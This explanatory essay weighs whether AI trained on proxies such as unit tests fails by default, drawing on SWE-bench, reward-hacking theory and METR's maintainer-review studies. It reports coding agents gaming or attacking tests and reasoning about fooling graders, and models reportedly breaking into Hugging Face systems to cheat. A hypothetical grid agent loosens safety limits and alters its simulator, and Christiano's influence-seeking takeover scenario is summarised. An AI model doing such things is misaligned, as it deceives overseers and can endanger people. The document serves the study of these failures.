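# What test-passing but unmergeable AI code implies for the thesis that proxy-trained systems fail by default

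## How AI-written code is tested, reviewed and used in training

An AI coding agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it read a software project, edit its files and run commands. A programmer describes a bug or a missing feature, and the agent works on the project until it has a change to propose. Developers usually judge such changes first by running automated tests, but projects would reject many of the changes that pass. In one study, project maintainers refused about half of the passing changes. People disagree about what this implies for a long-standing worry in AI safety research, that a system trained on a measurable stand-in for what its developers want will tend to fail at the real task.

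### From a proposed change to a merge

Programmers keep a project's files and their revision history in a repository, often hosted by the company GitHub. To change an open-source project (one whose code anybody may use, modify and share), a contributor edits a separate copy and then opens a pull request, a proposal to add those edits to the project's main code. As GitHub's *About pull requests* describes, automated checks run on the proposal, and other people comment on it line by line while the contributor revises it. A maintainer, who can accept or refuse changes, then merges the pull request or rejects it.

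Most of the automated checks are unit tests, short pieces of code that call one part of the program with a known input and compare the result with the right answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces one from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that a SymPy function called kernS crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The programmer who fixed the crash added a test that gives kernS that input and checks that it returns the expression 2x/(x−1). The test failed before the fix and passed after it, and it will fail again if the bug returns.

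Maintainers review code for problems that the tests don't cover. A reviewer may object that a change duplicates code the project already has, ignores its conventions, or will confuse whoever has to modify it later. Rejection is often provisional, since the reviewer can ask for changes and the contributor can try again. "Unmergeable" here therefore means only that a maintainer would reject the code as submitted.

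### How SWE-bench grades a patch

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this routine into a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after applying each human fix and kept only the pull requests where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294.

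For each task the agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It sees neither the human solution (the "gold patch") nor the tests. What it hands in is a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove, and the grading then runs as follows:

1. The grading program applies the agent's patch, together with the tests from the original pull request, to the old version of the repository.
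2. It runs the fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the human fix and passed after it. These check that the issue has gone.
3. It runs the pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after the human fix. These check that the patch has not broken something else.

A task counts as resolved only if every test in both sets passes. The score is the percentage of tasks resolved, and no person reads the patch at any point.

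Jimenez and colleagues give a median of 51 tests per task for existing behaviour, but only 40% of their tasks have more than one fail-to-pass test. In the other 60%, only one test checks whether the issue is fixed. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the benchmark runs only the tests in files that the original pull request touched, so a patch can break existing behaviour elsewhere in the project and still pass. They conclude that reported scores might be too high.

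Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks, and they flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. One task, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, required a warning message whose exact wording the issue didn't give. The screening left 500 tasks, which became SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from training.

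OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, while others have tests that cover too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers picked insufficient coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. These faults arise partly because the tests come from pull requests, where a programmer adds a test to confirm one particular change and has no reason to write one that can fairly judge every other way of making it.

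### Passing tests as a reward

Benchmarks use tests to measure existing models. The same kind of test can also be used to train a model, in at least two ways.

In supervised training, a model learns to reproduce examples. Jimenez and colleagues trained a small model on issues from another 37 repositories to generate the patch that the human programmer had written for each issue. Maintainers had accepted these patches, and the training target included whatever style and care had gone into them.

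Reinforcement learning needs no example solution. The developer gives the model a task, lets it make several attempts, and scores each attempt with a number, the reward. With tests as the source of reward, the simplest rule is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that attempts like the rewarded ones become more probable. In symbols, if r(x, y) is the reward for attempt y at task x, training looks for parameters θ that make the expected reward

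J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

as large as possible, where the average runs over the tasks and over the attempts that a model with parameters θ produces.

One common way of doing this compares each attempt with the average for its group. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a task and three pass. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Each passing attempt then counts as +0.625 and each failing one as −0.375, so the algorithm makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass, every difference is zero and the task has no further effect on the model, even if one attempt is much easier to read than another.

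Developers like this arrangement largely because the scoring costs so little. In *SWE-Factory* (2025), which describes a system for producing test-graded tasks automatically, a small commercial model built 269 working tasks from 671 GitHub issues, at an average of $0.045 each. Pass or fail came from the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, and this agreed with manual inspection in every case. The result is also repeatable. SWE-bench's official grading service runs each patch against a fixed copy of the repository in a sealed software environment, so the same patch gets the same result on every run, as *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes. A maintainer's review takes part of a working day, and a second maintainer may decide differently. Reinforcement learning needs verdicts on far too many attempts for people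 to review each one.

In the simplest case, developers reward a model only for passing tests. They can add other rewards, such as a style grade from a second model, and outsiders seldom know the exact mix used to train a commercial product.

### One function, four submissions

An invented example makes the rest of the vocabulary easier to fix. A project that stores temperature readings needs a function that returns the median of a list: the middle value once the numbers are in order, or the mean of the middle two if their count is even. Sensors sometimes drop out, so some lists contain a marker for a missing value. The request does not mention this, because everyone on the project knows it. Three tests accompany the request, and in this case the agent can read them:

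- the list 5, 1, 3 should give 3;
- the list 7, 1, 5, 3 should give 4;
- the list containing only 2 should give 2.

Four submissions arrive, and all of them pass.

Submission A is sound. It copies the list without the missing values, passes the copy to the median function in Python's standard library, and includes a line of documentation describing these steps.

Submission B always gives the right answer, even when the data has gaps, but it sorts the caller's own list. If a program passes in a day's readings in order of time, its list ends up in order of size. This mistake is easy to make because Python has two sorting commands. Dalke and Hettinger's *Sorting HOW TO* explains that one rearranges the original list and the other builds a new one. B also reimplements a routine that the library already contains, and it has no documentation.

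Submission C is a lookup table that holds the three tested lists and their expected answers, and it returns zero for any other list.

Submission D is short, tidy and documented. It passes the list directly to the library's median function, which works when no values are missing. The documentation for Python's *statistics* module gives an example with six entries, two of them missing. The function returns 16.35, but the median of the four real numbers is 18.75. Python's missing-value marker does not compare normally with other numbers, so the sort leaves the list out of order and the function averages the wrong two entries. No error message appears, and 16.35 is a believable temperature.

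A reviewer refuses B and C, and merges A and D. Nobody ever notices what is wrong with D. (The real library behaviour did come to light. A user raised it on the Python bug tracker (2018), and four years later the language's developers added a warning to the manual, in a change titled *Document NaN handling in statistics functions that sort or count*.)

The intended task is what the people who set the task want done, including what they did not write down. Here they want a median function that the rest of the project can rely on, even when readings are missing. The proxy is the measurable stand-in for the intended task, in this case the three tests. All four submissions pass all three tests and would earn the same reward of 1 in training, though only A does the intended task.

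The other three fall short through either omission or gaming. An omission is a shortfall in something the proxy does not measure, with no attempt to defeat the measure. B's rearranged list and missing documentation are omissions, as is D's mishandling of gaps. Gaming, which researchers also call reward hacking, means satisfying the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose, as C clearly does.

Held-out tests, which the agent cannot see while it works, would expose C with a single input such as the list 9, 4, 6. They would not catch B's missing documentation, and they would catch D only if whoever wrote them thought of missing values. Tests are also hard to keep secret on public projects. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the hidden tests required a parameter that the issue did not specify, and OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model, while working on the task, recalled the parameter from the project's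 published release notes. The four submissions also don't cover every possibility, since a solution could game the tests skilfully enough to get past the reviewer too.

### Two readings of the coding evidence

On one reading, coding agents are a real-world case of systems that fail their intended task by default because developers trained them on a proxy. Developers rewarded passing tests and got code that passes tests but that maintainers would still reject. People who hold this view expect the same pattern wherever developers train on a proxy, including in work where the failure is much harder to see.

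The other reading is that the evidence consists of faults that are already disappearing. Somebody refused B and C, customers complain about failures they can see, and companies that sell coding agents have strong commercial reasons to correct those failures soon. On this reading, we can learn little from the evidence about failures like D, which reviewers miss.

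## What "proxy-trained systems fail by default" claims

The two readings of the coding evidence disagree partly about facts and partly about what "fail by default" means. The phrase may mean only that coding agents' code could be better, or it may mean that such systems will one day do serious damage despite their developers' best efforts. Evidence that settles the first claim may have little bearing on the second.

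### What counts as failing, and as a default

The mildest meaning of "fail" is to fall short of the best attainable result. Submission B in the median example fails in this sense, because its programmer could have written submission A.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter meaning. It compares the trained system with a base policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, such as typical human driving or the model before further training. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for the proxy does worse on the true goal than the base policy did. An agent that learns to write working but unreadable code has not failed in this sense if it could not write working code before.

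"Fail" can also mean severe harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls any performance below a safety threshold catastrophic. The threshold is no higher than the best a policy could achieve if it were chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, useless and harmless. Catastrophic performance therefore requires some competence.

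The meaning of "by default" varies just as much. It may mean that systems fail when developers take no countermeasures, rewarding passing tests and releasing the result. It may mean that systems fail even when developers make the ordinary commercial effort, fixing what customers complain about and adding rewards for whatever the tests miss. Or it may mean that systems fail despite every known countermeasure, so that avoiding failure would take new science.

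### The weak, middle and strong versions

These meanings could combine in nine ways, but most of the argument concerns three claims.

The weak version is that training on a proxy leaves what the proxy omits worse than it could be, unless someone works on it specifically. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) takes a position close to this, comparing reward functions with commercial contracts, which routinely leave things out because some terms cost too much to enforce. It argues that perfect reward specification is likewise "routinely not possible", so researchers should plan for a lasting gap between what they reward and what they want. A good way to check the weak version in coding would be to train one copy of a model on tests alone and another on tests plus a reward for readability. The weak version gains support if maintainers refuse the first copy's code more often at equal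 test scores. If both copies write equally readable code, the extra reward was unnecessary and the weak version is wrong about readability.

The middle version is that ordinary commercial effort removes visible failures and leaves capable systems with failures nobody sees. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives the best-known account of how this might happen. In his account, machine learning makes it easier to achieve whatever people can measure, so reported crimes, for example, fall faster than crime does. For a while people notice such gaps and improve the proxies. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for anyone to understand well enough to correct, and people rely on further trial and error, which again aims at something measurable. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

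Coding results would strongly support the middle version if maintainers' refusals fell over several generations of models while careful audits kept finding as many hidden faults like submission D's. The version would lose support if hidden faults declined along with visible ones. It would also lose support if visible faults persisted for years despite everyone's efforts, because half of its claim is that commercial effort reduces visible faults. A maintainer's refusal is a visible failure, so unmergeable code is awkward evidence for this version.

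The strong version is that the remaining failures grow with capability until they cause severe, irreversible harm. The second half of Christiano's post describes one way this could happen. A trained system that seeks influence for its own ends would score well in training, because performing well is a way to gain influence. Many such systems could behave usefully for years and then fail together, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster, when people could no longer recover. Christiano finds it very plausible that influence-seeking arises "by default", and possible though less likely that it arises almost every time even when developers try hard to prevent it. He allows that such a system may not be pursuing the proxy at all, so bad proxies don't fully explain this kind of failure.

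Christiano describes what failure would look like but does not predict it as the likely outcome. In the comments under the post, he writes that his median expectation is that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and that if they fail, they will most likely still avoid the most overt failures for a long time. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he estimates that failure to align AI makes the future 10% worse in expectation, and adds that he made the number up. Carl Shulman, replying under the post, doubts that the halfway state of the middle version can last. He argues that people with fairly well-aligned systems would use them to repair the rest, while people who had lost the power to repair things would lose nearly all control.

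Coding evidence would favour the strong version if the worst damage from agents' failures kept rising with capability even as developers improved their safeguards. It would count against the strong version if more capable agents did less serious damage under the same amount of review. But maintainers can usually reverse a bad change using the project's revision history, so evidence from code could show damage getting worse but would seldom show damage that nobody could undo.

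### Ten hours of work

Whether a proxy-trained system fails can depend on which meaning of "fail" applies, as a small example shows. An agent has ten hours for a programming task. It spends x hours on making the code behave as the tests require and y hours on making it readable. The result is worth √x + √y to the project, so each extra hour on either job adds less value than the last. Before training, the agent spends two hours on each job and wastes the other six. Developers then reward it only for how the code behaves on the tests.

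| Hours (x, y) | Value as √x + √y | Value as ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), before training | 2.83 | 1.39 |
| (8, 2), idle hours put to use | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| (5, 5), the best split | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| (9.9, 0.1), nearly all on tests | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| (10, 0), the proxy's optimum | 3.16 | no lower limit |

With square roots, training on the proxy improves the agent's result from 2.83 to 3.16, well short of the 4.47 that the same ten hours could have produced. The agent fails in the mild sense but passes the *Correlated Proxies* test.

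The right-hand column replaces the square roots with natural logarithms. The best split is still (5, 5), but the value now falls without limit as the agent nears the proxy's optimum, because the logarithm of y does so as y approaches zero. The value drops below its starting point once the agent spends less than about 25 minutes on readability. Square roots might suit a script that somebody runs once and deletes, which is useful even if nobody can read it. Logarithms suit a program that other people must maintain for years, where unreadable code can do more harm than good.

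If the agent first puts its six idle hours into test behaviour, it reaches (8, 2) and the value rises in both columns. It starts taking hours from readability only after that. A developer who stopped checking at (8, 2) would conclude that the proxy works well.

Economists studied this pattern in people first. As *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) recounts, Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1991 that agents with several tasks shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easily measured ones.

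### When an omitted attribute collapses

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes the general case. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the proxy covers only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes, and each attribute has a minimum value.

Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly, use what that frees up to increase a measured attribute, and raise its score, so the state would not be final. The move to (10, 0) is an example of this trade. The theorem does not show that the final state is bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that it "may not even be suboptimal".

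The second theorem says that loss is unlimited if two conditions hold, meaning that optimising the proxy will eventually push the true value down to or below any given level, however low. The first condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable (formally, the set of feasible states above any given value is compact). Diminishing returns are enough to meet this condition if values and costs add up attribute by attribute and the cost of increasing any attribute further never approaches zero. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

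The square-root example does not meet the condition about floors. Readability cannot go below zero hours, and at zero the code is still worth 3.16. The logarithmic example meets the condition's intent but not its exact terms, because the theorem deals with values defined everywhere and the logarithm of zero is undefined. For real code, much therefore depends on how bad each omitted attribute can get. The worst documentation is none, and many projects survive that. Security has a far lower floor, since one exploitable line can cost a company more than the program ever earned.

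Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who can replace the proxy at regular intervals. If the agent might wreck an omitted attribute for a trivial gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If it takes from omitted attributes only to add to measured ones, the person can raise value at every step by always rewarding the attributes that matter most at that moment. In the square-root example, with 8 hours on tests and 2 on readability, an extra hour on readability adds about twice as much value as an extra hour on tests, so a developer would now start rewarding readability.

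This supports the view that commercial pressure will fix bad code, but the result requires more than willingness to make corrections. The agent must change the world slowly relative to how fast people react, and it must not interfere with the correction. People must also be able to see the current state of every attribute. A reviewer can see that submission B has no documentation, but nobody sees what is wrong with D, so nobody knows that the reward needs to change.

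### Proxies that rank behaviour in the wrong order

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) looks for proxies that would be safe whatever path training took. It calls a proxy and a true goal hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In its example, a robot can clean any of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a set of rooms with a higher score is never worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

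The tests in the median example are also hackable. Suppose a fifth programmer submits a copy of A with the function's name misspelt. The copy fails all three tests and earns 0, while the lookup table C earns 1. Any maintainer would prefer the misspelt copy, because it needs only one word corrected.

Their two main theorems reach different conclusions depending on which policies are available. If the policies include every small adjustment to the probabilities with which a system acts, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true goal does, apart from the useless case in which every policy scores the same. If there are only finitely many policies, and at least two of them behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the goal and still separates some policies from others. The first theorem seems to fit language models better,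 because training adjusts their probabilities by small amounts. Both theorems concern environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

Proxies also qualify as hackable very easily. One misranked pair of policies is enough, even if training would never find it, and Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the base-policy definition less strict. In 2022, before companies sold agents that could edit a whole repository, Skalse and colleagues wrote that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that developers had so far usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

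### A score that rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as training optimizes harder for a proxy. They used models of the GPT-3 generation, so the numbers are dated, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the experiment as the closest precursor to its own work.

Their proxy was a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Then they optimised a language model against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n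 sampling (drawing n answers and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest), and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose and then fell. Let d measure how far the optimised model has moved from where it started (the square root of a standard distance between probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and set the starting score to zero. The curves that fitted were

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

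R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects how quickly the true score improves at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, the formula gives a return to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Between the peak and the return to zero, the model is below its best but still better than before training. After that, it is worse than before training, as in the logarithmic column of the ten-hour example.

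Larger proxy models and more comparison data both reduced the damage, but language models of different sizes over-optimised by similar amounts. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the process than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is mild evidence against the idea that failures grow with capability, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes and warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so the curves might not hold for stronger ones. A gold model also doesn't capture the difference between what human judges choose and what people want. A test suite differs from a reward model as a proxy, too, because its results stay consistent however far training has gone.

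Whether the curve turns down at all depends on how often very large discrepancies between the goal and the measure occur, as *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves. The paper distinguishes cases where over-optimising is merely useless from cases where it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign case, in which the measure carries less and less information about the goal but the goal still reaches its maximum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises these results as showing that optimisation stays useful when extreme quality is more common than extreme discrepancy, and becomes harmful as extreme discrepancies come to dominate. Submission C, with a perfect score and no value, is an extreme discrepancy. Harm from training on tests therefore depends on how easily a model finds solutions like C compared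 with sound ones, which these results do not establish.

### A proof of the strong version, with conditions

Marklund and colleagues come closest to proving the strong version. In their model the designer gives the agent a fixed objective that scores outcomes, regardless of how the agent brings them about. The agent then finds the policy that scores best, given full knowledge of its environment. They ask how much information the objective must contain about the designer's real preferences if the result is to be safe, and derive a minimum:

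information ≥ (1/p) × D(v ‖ q)

In this formula, p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. The term v is the safety threshold, and q is roughly the value that results from maximising an arbitrary objective. D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between two biased coins that come up heads with probabilities v and q. The required information becomes enormous if particular outcomes are hard to bring about and maximising an arbitrary objective nearly always ends badly.

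One illustration of the thesis is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective rewards fewer power outages and more passes in simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages fall and the tests pass, but the grid is at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

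The proof assumes that learning how the designer feels about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. An extended version lets the agent generalise perfectly within known groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. Real models fit neither description well, since they generalise imperfectly across almost everything. The minimum also depends on quantities that nobody has measured. With v at 0.5, q at 0.01 and p at one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which any developer could supply. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that the designer might have to specify millions or billions of them.

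The objective in the model also never changes. Marklund and colleagues accept that most known reward hacking has been benign and that developers can usually patch a failure once they identify it, but they doubt that anyone could list all possible failures in advance. They also prove that if the agent's capabilities are suitably limited, even a crude objective can produce better results than having no AI.

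Other work gives reasons to expect failures to grow. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium* derives that the severity of gaming increases without limit as agents gain tools, but it assumes that the aspects of quality multiply with each combination of tools while developers add checks only in proportion to the number of tools. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that a proxy may appear to work under weak optimisation and then fail suddenly under strong optimisation. If so, a good record with today's coding agents is weaker evidence about their successors than it seems.

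These theorems show what can happen under stated conditions. They don't give rates, so they can't be used to calculate how many pull requests a maintainer will reject or how many bad ones will be merged.

### How MIRI argues from coding

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argues from observed cases. Its September report, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), treats unit tests as one proxy among many, alongside user ratings and benchmark scores, and argues that models trained on such measures learn high-scoring strategies that nobody intended.

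Most of the evidence that follows comes from coding and computer use. Early systems stumbled on simple exploits. For example, a simulated boat circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing its race. Recent agents write fixed answers into their solutions or attack the tests themselves, and some reason in their working notes about how to fool the grader. When developers block one route, agents often try another. After the Qwen Team blocked certain GitHub actions, its agents attempted the same thing with different commands. The most serious case is from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given.

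Rogero calls the results "mixed" on whether more capable models game more often. Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in agents, found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark for gaming, showed a similar pattern, but there the Claude models were the exception. SpecBench, another benchmark, showed that more capable models gamed less. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that one of the newest models cheated more often than any other public model it had run on the same set-up. Task difficulty complicates the comparison, because models that behave well on standard tasks may start gaming on harder ones.

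The strong version could survive this admission, since rarer failures may still do more damage each. Rogero claims that gaming grows more sophisticated with capability. But his evidence is a collection of incidents, and newer models also get harder tasks, more tools and closer scrutiny, all of which would make their exploits look more elaborate. He reports partial success with tests that are harder to exploit, monitoring of models' written reasoning, and inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that gaming is acceptable so that it does not learn to game against instructions. He concludes that nobody has yet found a solution that holds up as capabilities grow. This does not show that ordinary effort must fail. Ajeya Cotra makes a separate argument that correcting visible failures may teach a system to hide the rest.

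Rogero's definition of reward hacking is also wider than gaming as defined here. He counts a medical model that learned to recognise which hospital a chest scan came from, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. But nearly all his coding cases are gaming in the narrow sense, so they are mainly evidence about submissions like C. Few involve ordinary carelessness like B's, and a list of discovered cases can't include a fault like D's until somebody notices it.

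## How often test-passing code is refused by maintainers

MIRI's list of exploits can't be used to estimate how often agents hand in ordinary careless code like submission B. That requires reviewing every patch in a sample, good or bad. METR has done this twice, first with its own staff as reviewers and then with the projects' maintainers.

### Eighteen tasks and a first review

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, followed a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although the models of the time did well on benchmarks. METR suspected that the benchmarks failed to measure part of the job. The update used 18 issues from two projects in the trial: 15 from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library of about 8 million lines, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool of about 100,000 lines. Human maintainers had needed between 20 minutes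 and four hours for each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. One issue was a request for a function that cuts a string only between visible characters, so that an emoji built from several codes stays whole.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues in a simple agent setup, without seeing the human programmers' tests. METR discarded the runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub. The agent passed all the tests in 38% of runs (±19 points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches and judged that none could be merged as written.

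Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked documentation that the project required, and three broke its formatting or typing rules. Two had other quality problems, such as brittle or verbose code, and one got the core function wrong. Most of these faults were about as common in the patches that failed the tests. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four mergeable, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole job. The average for all 15 was 42 minutes.

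Four patches are too few to show how often code that passes its tests still needs real work. If half of all passing patches were mergeable, a reviewer would still find all four unmergeable about one time in 16. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the code, and they did not maintain either project. Both projects have stricter rules than most software, and METR spent only a few hours on the agent's instructions. The study does show that code can pass its tests and still need real work.

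### Four maintainers and 296 patches

For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the tests. These were some of the patches produced when Epoch AI, a research institute, ran five models on the same 95 issues. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches, which METR picked at random from the solutions the projects had originally merged.

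The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch, though they could sometimes have guessed. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason for any refusal, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. They saw the same issue several times with different solutions, so METR checked whether they grew harsher or more lenient with repetition and found no sign of either.

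METR counted every patch that failed the tests as a refusal. This would understate the agents' performance if the tests rejected many good patches. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found a valid solution for only one issue. Correcting for that rate made little difference to the results.

### Adjusting for human patches that maintainers refused

The maintainers accepted 32 of the 47 human patches, or about 68%, even though the projects had merged all of them years earlier. Most of the rejected patches were close to mergeable. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them as at least 80% of the way there.

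METR treats this 68% as the score of a fully competent contributor and divides each model's merge rate by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's solutions, the adjusted rate is 0.34/0.68, or 50%. The test score needs no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

Averaged over the five models, the test score is 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted merge rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment the gap is 34.9 points. The two gaps together also give the averages behind them. If s is the average test score and m the average unadjusted merge rate, both in per cent, then

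s − m = 34.9, and

s − m/0.68 = 24.2.

Subtracting one line from the other gives m/0.68 − m = 10.7, so m is about 23 and s about 58. The models resolved about 58% of the issues according to the tests. Maintainers would have merged solutions to about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. They therefore refused about 60% of the patches that passed the tests, or a little over 40% after the adjustment. METR summarizes the adjusted share as roughly half, which is somewhat more than these averages imply.

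Dividing by 0.68 is correct if maintainers refuse 32% of sound patches by chance and never accept an unsound one. If they accept some unsound patches, the adjustment overstates the share of the models' solutions that are sound. For example, if they accept 10% of unsound patches, a merge rate of 34% means that (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or 41%, of the solutions were sound, rather than 50%. The adjustment could also understate the share, because maintainers may have recognised some human patches as code already in their project and accepted them more readily.

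The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. From sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's standard errors don't include this error. Over that range, the adjusted gap would run from about 16 to 29 points, so its size is much less certain than its existence.

METR also tried a more lenient standard that counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Under this standard, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8. About a third of the gap therefore came from patches that needed only finishing touches.

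### Reasons for refusal

METR sorted the refusals into four groups: poor code quality, damage to other code, failure of the core function, and no recorded reason. Code quality covers verbose code and code that ignores the project's standards. A core failure is more serious because the patch passed the tests without properly resolving the issue. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR's report as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals to core failures. Maintainers would therefore still refuse some test-passing code even if they stopped caring about style.

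The mix of faults varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but it produced many patches whose only fault was code quality, on issues where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

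METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model succeeds at half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
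| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 passed the tests slightly more often than Opus 4, but its time horizon was half as long when maintainers judged the code. A buyer who compared only the test scores would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for writing code that maintainers accept. The individual horizons are rough because most SWE-bench issues take people similar amounts of time and METR had to extrapolate beyond that range. METR trusts only the general finding that tests overstate the horizon by a large factor, roughly seven for Sonnet 4.5.

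### Whether the gap is growing

If developers improve mainly what tests measure, test scores should rise faster than merge rates. METR's data lean that way. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates, with a standard error of 5.5. That falls short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the estimate moves a great deal when the sample changes:

| Sample | Average gap, in points | Yearly growth of the gap (standard error) |
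|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Without GPT-5 | 20.6 | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 | 23.7 (10.5) |

METR left GPT-5 out of one comparison because it was not the best model on the benchmark at release. Leaving it out cuts the estimated growth in the gap between test pass rates and maintainer acceptance rates by more than half. The gap is large in every row, though it appears to have shrunk in scikit-learn, the only project with two reviewers.

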